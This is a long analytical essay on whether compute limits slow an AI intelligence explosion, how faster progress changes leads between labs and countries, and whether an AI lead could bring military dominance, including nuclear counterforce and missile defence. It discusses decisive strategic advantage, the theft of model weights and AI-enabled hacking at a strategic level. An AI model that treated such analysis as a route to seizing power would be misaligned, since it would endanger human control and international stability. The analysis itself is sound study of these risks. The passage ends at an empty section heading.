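In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive. They suggest labs could give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Tadepalli, whose model appeared a month later, also leaves experiment compute to future research.

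### What labs spend their research compute on

Better data on spending came out in 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute budget in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu, two Chinese companies that had published their spending when they went public. The rest of each budget went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

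OpenAI therefore spent about nine dollars on other research for every dollar of final training, while Whitfill and Wu assumed 33 cents. An error of the same size every year would not affect their estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over time would.

Automated researchers also compete with experiments for chips. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, and it may still be small.

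Spending data also suggest that Aschenbrenner's estimate of the returns to research is too high, because it leaves out the growth in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues use a growth rate of roughly threefold a year for lab staff, chips and algorithmic efficiency alike. Crediting the efficiency gains to the researchers alone, rather than also to the chips, would imply that doubling the number of researchers doubles efficiency.

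Researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If labs spend their money efficiently, a 1% increase in staff alone raises research effort by about a third of a per cent. Doubling the staff without adding compute would improve efficiency by only 26% (2^(1/3) = 1.26). Attributing all the gains to labour would therefore overstate its returns by a factor of three. If labour and compute were complements, the error would grow as the workforce grew.

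Compute will probably keep growing during an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. This growth would help, but it is very small compared with a million-fold increase in labour.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly calculate that, for AI's acceleration of research to sustain itself, each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Even if Anthropic's engineers are right that AI makes them four times as productive, the gain is only about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimate the effect, but that the gain per point is increasing.

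### Interviews with five AI researchers

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined research labour increasing 900-fold, as Davidson and Houlden assume, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Most said the main constraint would be the time it takes to run experiments. They expected AI progress to become 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were.

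The middle columns of the table show how much faster each improvement would make the experimental part of a project. The overall estimates from Researchers 2 and 3 were for other periods and are scaled here to ten years.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Time for ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× | 4–5 years |
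| 2 | 1.5–2× | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs | 3 years |
| 3 | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× | 6 months |
| 4 | 2–5× | 2–5× | "Massively" faster | 3–4 years |
| 5 | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× | 1–2 years |

Only Researcher 3, and perhaps Researcher 5, expected ten years of progress in one year. The scenario the researchers considered has far less labour than Aschenbrenner's, but this makes little difference if compute is the constraint. If compute is fixed and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 0.7, 900 times as much labour raises research effort 4.5-fold, while a million times as much raises it 5-fold.

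The interviews may understate the possible speedup, because the imaginary AIs were only as capable as the employees they replaced and the estimates cover all AI progress, including the part that comes from more compute. On the other hand, Forethought found the five interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

### Whether better experiments can make up for scarce compute

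In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner replies that researchers can try most ideas on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. The original transformer needed only eight chips for a few days. He expects that by 2027 a lab's training cluster could run 100,000 GPT-4-sized experiments in a year.

Small experiments can miss good ideas, though. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A lab that tested it only on the smaller models might have given up on it. The transformer's advantage also grows with scale, so small experiments could understate it. Experiments the size of GPT-4 would catch many such ideas, but not those that help only in much larger models.

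There is also good evidence that researchers don't need a fixed number of near-frontier experiments. Forethought notes that the number that could be run worldwide fell over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments had been a strict limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This makes a σ near zero hard to believe, although labs may still need some large experiments to check what they learn from small ones.

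Extrapolation from small experiments also has to keep improving to support continued acceleration. A lab that can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size can run a thousand times as many, but the gain comes only once.

Aschenbrenner's second source of compute savings is avoiding mistakes. His colleagues at AI labs agreed that most projects could use 3 to 10 times less compute if researchers avoided bugs, got experiments right the first time and ran only the most informative ones. Forethought's interviewees were less sure, and their estimates of the savings from avoiding bugs alone ranged from 5% to fivefold. They added that labs usually use small experiments to remove bugs before starting large ones. Careful checking would therefore save less on large experiments.

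Aschenbrenner also expects automated researchers to develop much better intuition. An intern at a leading lab told him that a senior researcher kept rejecting proposed experiments because the results were already predictable. AIs could learn from every experiment the lab had ever run, and perhaps predict whether a training run would succeed after the first 1%. If a lab started 100 equally large experiments and stopped 90 of them at that point, it would use as much compute as 10.9 complete experiments (10 + 90 × 0.01). This would reduce compute use about ninefold, but the lab would need to predict correctly which experiments to stop.

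Some evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The comparison does not show how much compute the better decisions would save. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that many people were already good at choosing experiments, and that random variation in the results limited how much better anyone could become.

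More efficient algorithms would free compute for further experiments. If efficiency doubles, a lab can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips, which effectively doubles K in the production function. But the gain also improves the best model the lab can train, so the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same. This reply therefore again depends on how well small experiments predict large ones.

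Some improvements need little compute. Aschenbrenner expects large gains from unhobbling, and one interviewee thought a shortage of talent limited fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) more than a shortage of compute did. Aschenbrenner also suggests running experiments on the chips that normally serve customers, which he thinks could provide at least ten times more compute. The gain would be smaller than that, because the automated researchers would need many of those chips to run on.

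Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. Aschenbrenner's main forecast is for almost exactly this growth, so Forethought takes his scenario seriously but considers it less likely than not.

### Why academics contribute so little

The best counterargument Aschenbrenner had heard came from his friend James Bradbury. If more research effort would speed up progress so much, tens of thousands of academic researchers should contribute much more to it than they do. Most of the work on frontier algorithms seems to come from perhaps a thousand people inside the labs. Bradbury's explanation is that the academics don't have enough compute.

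Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand academics are comparable to the labs' researchers, and that until recently most of them did not work on language models. He says those who did lacked the labs' accumulated knowledge, so they often worked on the wrong problems or compared their ideas with badly tuned models. He adds that automated researchers would be much faster than academics and could read every paper in the field.

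The strength of the objection depends heavily on how many academics there are. Suppose they have 1% of the labs' compute and the two inputs again have equal weight.

| Academic labour compared with the labs' | Academic research effort if σ is 2 | Academic research effort if σ is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times as much | 5.2 times the labs' | 5% of the labs' |
| The same amount | 30% of the labs' | 4% of the labs' |

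If there are 20 times as many academics and they are just as good, their small contribution is strong evidence that labour can't replace compute. If the relevant academics only match the labs' researchers, they should contribute less than the labs even when labour is a good substitute. Aschenbrenner's reply therefore greatly weakens the objection. But some of the academics' disadvantages he lists, such as not knowing which problems matter in frontier training, probably result from their having too little compute to train frontier models.

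Aschenbrenner also gives an example that suggests compute is less of a limit. Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more compute for experiments than OpenAI, yet it did not seem to be making much faster algorithmic progress. In a more recent case noted by Epoch AI, DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But a follower can learn from the leader which ideas work and skip many of the experiments, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that the leader could do without them.

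### The time a final training run takes

Even if research became much faster, a lab would still have to train each new model. Suppose it normally spends nine months on research and three on the final training run. Making the research ten times faster would reduce the total from 12 months to 3.9, so new models would appear only about three times as often.

Aschenbrenner suggests using one OOM of efficiency gains to shorten the training run, which would solve most of this problem. Training would take about nine days and the whole cycle 1.2 months, so models would appear ten times as often. But each would have only a tenth of the effective compute of a full three-month run, so if a lab gained five OOMs of efficiency in a year, its finished models would reflect only about four of them.

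A lab could instead move chips from experiments to training. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a lab using all its research chips could complete a year's final training runs in about five weeks, if it could divide the work among that many chips. It would have to stop its experiments during those weeks.

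## What faster progress does to a lead

There are two ways to measure a lead. The lead time is how long the follower takes to reach the level the leader has now. The capability gap is the distance between them at one moment, in OOMs of effective compute. If both progress at the same steady rate,

capability gap = lead time × rate of progress

A lag of seven months is towards the upper end of the estimates for China in 2026. At Aschenbrenner's trend of one OOM a year, that lag gives the leader about 0.6 OOM more effective compute, or roughly four times as much. At five OOMs a year, the same lag gives it 2.9 OOMs more, or about 800 times as much.

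This is why Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect that small differences in technical skill between AI companies could become large differences in capability and power.

### Leads of two months, seven months and two years

The following illustrative model uses the numbers in Situational Awareness, which contains no such calculation. Two countries each progress at one OOM a year until they automate AI research. Each then gains five OOMs at a steady rate over 12 months, before returning to one OOM a year. The leader automates its research in month 0 and the follower in month 7. The table gives their levels in OOMs above the first automated researcher.

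| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 5.6 | 5 | 0.6 |

The lead time is seven months throughout, but the gap in OOMs changes. It grows for the first seven months, because only the leader has automated researchers. It then stays at 2.9 OOMs for five months while both climb at the same rate, and shrinks once the leader has slowed down. If the leader made no further progress after its fifth OOM, the gap would close completely in month 19.

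At the old rate, 2.9 OOMs of progress would take almost three years. Davidson and Houlden note that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came three years after GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

Other lead times give very different gaps.

| Lead time | Gap at the start | Largest gap | Time at the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.2 OOM (1.5×) | 0.8 OOM (7×) | 10 months |
| 7 months | 0.6 OOM (4×) | 2.9 OOMs (800×) | 5 months |
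| 2 years | 2 OOMs (100×) | 6 OOMs (1,000,000×) | 12 months |

With a two-year lead, the leader finishes its intelligence explosion a year before the follower's begins. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate that six OOMs could mean 1,000 times as many AIs, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. *AI 2027*, a related scenario forecast, puts other companies three to nine months behind the leader, which would give gaps of 1.3 to 3.8 OOMs in this model.

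A two-month lead may matter even less than the table suggests. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can take three months or more. If both countries finished a new model every three months, with the follower two months behind, their best finished models would be equally capable for one month in three.

The gap also depends on how long the explosion lasts. If the five OOMs took six months, a seven-month lead would produce a gap of 5.1 OOMs, because the leader would finish before the follower started. If they took three years, the gap would peak at 1 OOM.

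Progress could also accelerate. Chan and colleagues use estimates of the returns to research between 1.2 and 1.9 to calculate that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about 1.5 years, if no other bottleneck emerged. If both countries were moving at that speed, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace.

### Whether the follower ever catches up

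Aschenbrenner writes that being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar view, in which the gap can only grow, at an increasing rate, once AI research is automated. Even a small lead would then become insurmountable.

The model does not support this. If two developers follow the same accelerating path, the capability gap between them widens, but the follower still reaches each level seven months after the leader. When the leader's progress slows, the gap narrows. For the follower to stay behind for good, the leader would have to keep progressing faster than the follower, or use its temporary advantage to stop the follower.

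The first of these is possible. RAND describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which a country with better AI deploys it widely, reinvests the proceeds, and so keeps pulling ahead. The leader could, for example, use its extra income to buy more chips. Reinvestment of this kind would lengthen the lead time itself, which a faster pace shared by both countries would not do.

### How many months a secret is worth

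The same formula also gives the time a follower needs to make up an advantage, which is the advantage in OOMs divided by the follower's rate of progress.

| Advantage | Follower gains 1 OOM a year | 2 OOMs a year | 5 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6 months | 3 months | 1.1 months |
| 10× | 12 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 100× | 24 months | 12 months | 4.8 months |

If American secrets are worth a factor of 10 to 100, as Aschenbrenner expects, a follower improving its algorithms and adding chips at the normal rate would need one to two years to make up for lacking them. If the follower were gaining five OOMs a year, the same secrets would keep it behind for only about ten weeks to five months. To stay a full year ahead at that rate, American labs would need secrets worth a factor of 100,000.

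Faster progress shortens the time needed to make up a given gap only once the follower has sped up too. A country that has not automated its research still needs a year to make up a factor of 10, however fast the leader is moving. Lacking secrets that would help it build its first automated researcher therefore delays the follower much longer than lacking secrets afterwards.

### Why faster progress might narrow a lead

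Suppose both countries speed up at the same time, perhaps because a company sells its automated researcher to everyone. The gap stays at 0.6 OOM, but the follower now closes it in 1.4 months instead of seven.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* makes a general argument of this kind. In it, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo corrects his 2019 post about "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA), meaning enough superiority to take over the world. He had argued that if AI changed the world 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution did, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a DSA, and that a developer had a reasonable chance of keeping that lead for a few years.

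Kokotajlo confused a lead in unpublished ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a developer needs ten times as many unpublished ideas to stay the same number of months ahead.

He compares two developers to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. The same is true of the developers if each relies only on its own ideas. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if most of the acceleration came from a wind blowing on both cars, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

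With the numbers used here, the leader would gain five OOMs in a year, 4.5 of them from public discoveries that the follower could use at once. If the follower found nothing by itself, the gap would grow from 0.6 to 1.1 OOMs. At the follower's new speed, that is a lead of about three months, down from seven.

The effect on a lead therefore depends largely on where the discoveries happen. Aschenbrenner expects them to come from automated researchers inside a few secretive labs, so little of the progress would be shared. Before full automation, however, much of it may still be available to everyone. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace 2014), a reading-group discussion of Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, Grace points out that an AI project at first gets most of its improvements from the rest of the world, which must then be improving about as fast. In the same discussion, the AI researcher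 Paul Christiano agrees that very fast changes in capability could give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise.

One reader of Kokotajlo's review objects that spying and leaks depend on people, so they may not speed up as much as research does. If an idea always takes two months to leak, the delay puts the follower 0.2 OOM behind at the normal rate and 0.8 OOM behind during the explosion. Kokotajlo agrees that this will help the leader but doubts it will be enough. Another reader asks whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo concedes that it might. If so, a leader could have fewer months to spare and still be strong enough to win.

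*Parker Whitfill's quick takes* raises a different problem for the leader. Suppose OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop the earlier models. The replies suggest that OpenAI would keep its best model for internal use, limit how much outsiders could use it, or sell weaker or more specialised models, but none of these measures would help if someone stole the weights.

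Even without leaks, a follower eventually reaches any fixed level of ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of better algorithms: developers with less money can train a model of a given ability, and every developer can train a better model with the money it has. The richest developer is therefore the first to reach a dangerous ability, such as designing a weapon. Others reach it later, even if they are far behind, but by then the richest has a better model.

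### Copying, less compute and a lower ceiling

The next table returns to the seven-month lead and changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows how long the follower takes to reach the level the leader had in month 12.

| Assumption | Gap in month 12 | Lead time from month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.9 OOMs | 7 months |
| Follower copies each new method after two months | 0.8 OOM | 2 months |
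| Follower runs at half speed for lack of compute | 4.0 OOMs | 19 months |
| Explosion yields 2 OOMs in a year instead of 5 | 1.2 OOMs | 7 months |

Copying affects the gap most, reducing it by more than two OOMs. The largest change in the lead time is a one-year extension, caused by a shortage of compute.

The copying case assumes that the follower lacks only methods and can use them as soon as it gets them. The gap reaches 1.3 OOMs before the first stolen methods arrive in month 2, then falls to 0.8 OOM. If the delay were four months, as between o1 and R1, the gap in month 12 would be 1.7 OOMs. With a six-month delay it would be 2.5 OOMs, almost as large as without copying.

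In the half-speed case, the follower still automates its research in month 7 but needs two years to gain its five OOMs. It falls further behind until month 12, when the leader slows to one OOM a year. The follower is still gaining 2.5 OOMs a year, so it starts to catch up. Half speed is an arbitrary choice. If research speed were proportional to compute, a country with an eighth of the chips would progress at an eighth of the speed.

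A lower ceiling can affect a lead differently from slower progress. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a "bumpy" scenario, in which AI improves its own software rapidly but slows down after about three OOMs. At five OOMs a year, the leader would reach that point after 7.2 months. The gap would still peak at 2.9 OOMs, but only for about a week, and it would be back to 0.6 OOM by the middle of month 15. The leader would have little time to use its advantage.

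The next stage could then favour the follower. Further gains would have to come from better chips and, eventually, from AI and robots building far more of them. Forethought expects power to be more widely distributed then, and thinks countries with a strong industrial base and permissive regulation, such as China, would be more likely to take part. It estimates that software alone could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude in total, so an early slowdown is far from certain.

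Cunningham and colleagues suggest how such a slowdown could happen. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would still need half as much as before, so the total gain would be a factor of two, or 0.3 OOM. They call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They also think AI could accelerate mainly in areas where answers are easy to check. In that case, the leader could be far ahead in those areas and only slightly ahead in others.

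### Chips are harder to steal than researchers

If compute for experiments is the bottleneck in an intelligence explosion, progress is slower and the gap between leader and follower is smaller, but the lead is more secure because much of it lies in chips, which a spy cannot copy. If research labour matters most, progress is faster and the gap is larger, but a follower that steals the model weights gets the same automated researchers.

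Suppose the follower has an eighth of the leader's chips and steals the leader's weights in month 7, so their models are equally good. If labour matters most, the leader continues to progress at five OOMs a year. The follower can run only an eighth as many AI researchers, but it still progresses at 71% of the leader's speed if, as Aschenbrenner assumes, a million times the effort makes research only ten times faster. By month 12 the leader is 0.6 OOM ahead again, which is two months of progress at the follower's speed.

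Now suppose experiments are the bottleneck, so the leader gains two OOMs a year and the follower half that. By month 12 the gap is only 0.4 OOM, but the follower needs five months to reach the level the leader has then. The leader has regained a month of lead for every month since the theft. Good security would still matter, because experimental results can leak too, and a follower that copies them saves the compute needed to produce them.

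Aschenbrenner thinks China might win the race even if theft only let it catch up, because it might outbuild the United States and be less cautious. With the chips each country had in 2026, the United States would be more likely to pull ahead again after a theft, provided it did not slow down. But the faster the intelligence explosion, the more of the American lead a theft would give to China.

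## Whether a one- or two-year lead would decide a military contest

A lead in AI brings military power only if the leader can turn it into better armed forces before the follower catches up. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that such a lead could be decisive by comparing it to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War at 20 to 30 years. Coalition forces had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. He counts 292 coalition dead and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. The coalition lost 31 tanks and the Iraqis more than 3,000.

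Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, as large as the coalition's lead in the Gulf War. He adds that even a one-year lead might be enough, but by the same arithmetic it would equal only ten years of ordinary progress.

### Whether weapons would improve ten times faster

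The arguments for a tenfold speedup concern AI research, which takes place on computers. The comparison with the Gulf War holds only if weapons development speeds up by the same factor. The table multiplies the lead by the speed of military progress to give the technological gap in years of ordinary progress.

| Speed of military progress | 7-month lead | 1-year lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
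| 2 times normal | 1.2 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| 5 times normal | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 10 times normal | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 30 times normal | 17.5 years | 30 years | 60 years |

Engineers have to build and test a weapon as well as design it. If half the development time goes on physical work that AI can't speed up, AI can at most double the speed of development, and a two-year lead gives at most four years of progress at the normal rate. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligences would do as much of the testing as possible in simulation, and that robots would do the rest at ten times human speed or more. The tenfold rate therefore depends on robots, or on simulations good enough to replace most physical tests.

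There is little evidence yet on how much AI speeds up science in general. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) found very few measurements and no sound way to project them forward. It quotes Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, and two sceptics who think AI might slow science down by making flawed theories more useful.

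### What decided the Gulf War

Technology may also explain less of the coalition's victory than Aschenbrenner assumes. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) asked why only 240 of the coalition's 795,000 troops died, a rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. According to Biddle, the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis overall, whereas Aschenbrenner writes that it barely matched them. But in several important battles the Iraqis had at least equal numbers and still inflicted almost no losses.

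Biddle argues that the coalition's weapons were so effective because skilled soldiers used them against an enemy that made serious mistakes. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles showed the Americans where to aim and did not stop their shells. Iraqi observers also failed to warn the main force that a ground attack was coming, so many crews were probably outside their tanks when it began.

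In exercises at the US Army's National Training Center, American units with the newest tanks almost always lost to a skilled opponent with simulated Soviet T-72s, the tank Iraq's Republican Guard used. Biddle also used computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which 68 American armoured vehicles attacked an Iraqi brigade.

| Simulated conditions | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the real battle | 2 |
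| Iraqis dig in properly and receive a warning | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive a warning but don't dig in properly | About 2 |
| Iraqis make both mistakes, Americans lack thermal sights | 16 |
| Iraqis make both mistakes, Americans lack thermal sights and air supremacy | 40 |
| Iraqis make both mistakes, Americans attack in a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

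When the simulated Iraqis made neither mistake, they lost only about 30 vehicles, fewer than the Americans did. But correcting only one mistake hardly helped them as long as the Americans kept their full technological advantage.

Daryl Press replied that either technology or skill alone was enough to produce a rout. He argued that Iraqi tanks at Wadi al Batin hit American ones at close range but could not penetrate their armour. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, answers that at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than 11 hits there, but still destroyed four American tanks. Press's other example was Burqan, where US Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss. Biddle objects that the coalition mostly had to attack prepared positions, which is harder than defending.

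Press and Biddle disagree partly about what needs explaining. Press wanted to explain a one-sided victory, and Biddle the exceptionally low losses. Aschenbrenner's argument requires both, because he expects the leader to destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". A rival that fought much better than Iraq did could inflict significant casualties even if it lost.

A large AI lead might still be decisive against a competent army, for two reasons. First, better technology left the defender less room for error in the simulations, so an attacker with a larger lead than the coalition's might be able to exploit even small mistakes. Second, AI could supply some of the skill. Pruet and colleagues describe traps in which a move looks attractive and turns out badly only several steps later. A side whose AI plans further ahead could set traps that its opponent cannot foresee.

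### From invention to fielding

In 1991 the coalition's soldiers already had better weapons and had trained with them. A superintelligence's weapon designs would be worth much less until factories had built the weapons and the armed forces had learned to use them. If a country could replace a tenth of its equipment each year, a two-year lead would let it replace only a fifth before the follower began to re-equip.

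Armed forces also tend to adopt new technology slowly. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months in AI models is militarily meaningless because armed forces need years to absorb new models. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks the military impact of AI depends mainly on how armed forces absorb it. He compares a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

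War can speed up deployment considerably. By mid-2024 open-source trackers had recorded about 2,800 strikes by Russia's Lancet drones, which cost $30,000–35,000 each and often destroyed equipment worth millions. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article on military AI, concludes that fast deployment and testing in battle produce more effective weapons than abundant resources do. Cheap weapons can therefore reach the battlefield quickly, but this favours whoever deploys fastest, even a country like Russia that has no leading AI industry.

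Aschenbrenner proposes robot factories as the answer to the problem of production. In Situational Awareness he describes robotics as mainly a software problem, which automated researchers could solve. He allows a few years for solving it, testing in the physical world and building the first robots. But that delay could outlast the lead. If the leader reaches superintelligence two years before the follower but then needs three years to get its robot factories running, the follower will have its own superintelligence a year before those factories open.

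Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that current models also have poor vision and often make mistakes when reasoning about physical objects. Pimpale attributes this to a shortage of suitable training data, and expects rapid improvement if labs decide to invest in it.

Once robots can build more robots, Aschenbrenner expects economic growth of 30% a year or more, possibly several doublings a year. The leader could then produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones. The size of this advantage depends on the growth rate. Suppose two equally large economies grow at 3% a year, and the leader's industrial expansion begins two years before the follower's.

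| Leader's growth during the expansion | Leader's economy relative to the follower's after two years |
|---|---|
| 30% a year | 1.6 times as large |
| One doubling a year | 3.8 times as large |
| Two doublings a year | 15 times as large |

If the follower then expands just as fast, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's stays the same. At 30% growth a year, a two-year head start is therefore not enough for the leader to overwhelm the follower by production alone. Aschenbrenner writes that the leader's GDP would far exceed the follower's within a decade. At this rate it would be about ten times as large, but only if the follower had no industrial expansion of its own during that decade.

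Hacking needs no factories, and Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligences might be able to use it to shut down an enemy's armed forces before anyone had built new weapons. AI is already good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The two strongest American models succeeded in most of their attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, a test also given to Kimi K3. But a company network is a much easier target than a military command system, and defenders can use AI to find and repair their flaws.

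### What a disarming strike would need

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War cannot show whether better technology would defeat a nuclear power. Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let the leading side destroy even this capability. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and thousands of interceptors for each missile that survives.

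Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined the idea in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) and discussed the article on the *80,000 Hours* podcast in March 2026. An attacker could try to destroy every nuclear weapon at once, disable the systems that give the order to retaliate, or intercept the retaliation. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make any of these methods reliable enough, unless it advances faster than other countries can adapt. Pimpale, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), is more inclined to agree with Aschenbrenner.

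An attacker needs near-perfect reliability because a few surviving weapons can destroy several cities. If it has to hit 100 launchers and has an independent 99% chance of hitting each, its chance of hitting them all is only 37%. To raise that to 99%, it needs a 99.99% chance with each launcher.

Submarines are the hardest targets, and one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Seawater blocks radar, modern submarines make very little noise, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Pimpale also suggests using satellites with lasers, which could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow them. The defender could jam the sensors, use decoys or play recordings of submarine noise underwater. Winter-Levy cites the analyst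 Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

Twenty years of progress might take less than 20 years, though. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. That would bring a century of progress by 2040, before the last of the 12 planned American Columbia-class submarines makes its first deployment. The defender's slow procurement would then be a weakness, although AI might also suggest quick countermeasures.

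Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which they can move and hide. AI can search satellite images far faster than human analysts and greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bombard. The defender can respond by hanging nets over roads, building decoy trucks or attacking the satellites. Nets and decoys are much simpler than the technology they would defeat, so a country behind in AI could still use them. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* also suggests that states might use the new technologies themselves to restore the balance, although it is not yet clear how.

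Pimpale argues that a surprise attack in peacetime would avoid much of the search, because most of the defender's trucks would be in known garrisons and only a few of its submarines would be at sea. Missiles fired from the attacker's submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, before the defender's leaders could decide on a response. This would make the attack considerably easier, but only while the defender suspected nothing. A government that saw a rival launching thousands of interceptors could send out its trucks and keep more submarines at sea.

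Command systems have several layers of protection. The United States has more than 150 separate systems for controlling its nuclear forces, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. An attacker can't test its malware on the real networks, because the test might look like the start of a war. Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the crew to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a response automatically. Pimpale also thinks an outright hack of warning systems is unlikely, but expects AI to find ways to delay or confuse them.

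### The cost of missile defence

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. Aschenbrenner's example is Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99%. If those had been nuclear missiles, three would still have got through. Intercontinental missiles are also harder to stop because they travel at 20 times the speed of sound and can release decoys along with their warheads.

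According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for such missiles, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. At that rate, stopping the 200 warheads from one surviving submarine would take about 1,400 interceptors, or seven per warhead. An average of 0.7 warheads would still get through, even if there were no decoys and the interceptors failed independently. Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable to put about 100,000 interceptors in space and thousands more on the ground.

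The argument depends on how much each side has to spend to counter the other. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence loses. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000, the defence wins. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and the article forecasts a tenfold reduction in military costs by the mid-2030s. That would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the attacker would still have to deal with cheap decoys.

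Even a tenfold reduction in cost would be difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of the cost of aerospace products is intellectual labour. Research and overheads make up 49–69% of their spending, so costs would fall two- to threefold if AI did all of that work for free. For a tenfold reduction, the remaining cost, which is production, including materials and technicians' wages, would also have to fall by roughly 70–80%.

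### How much certainty an attacker would want

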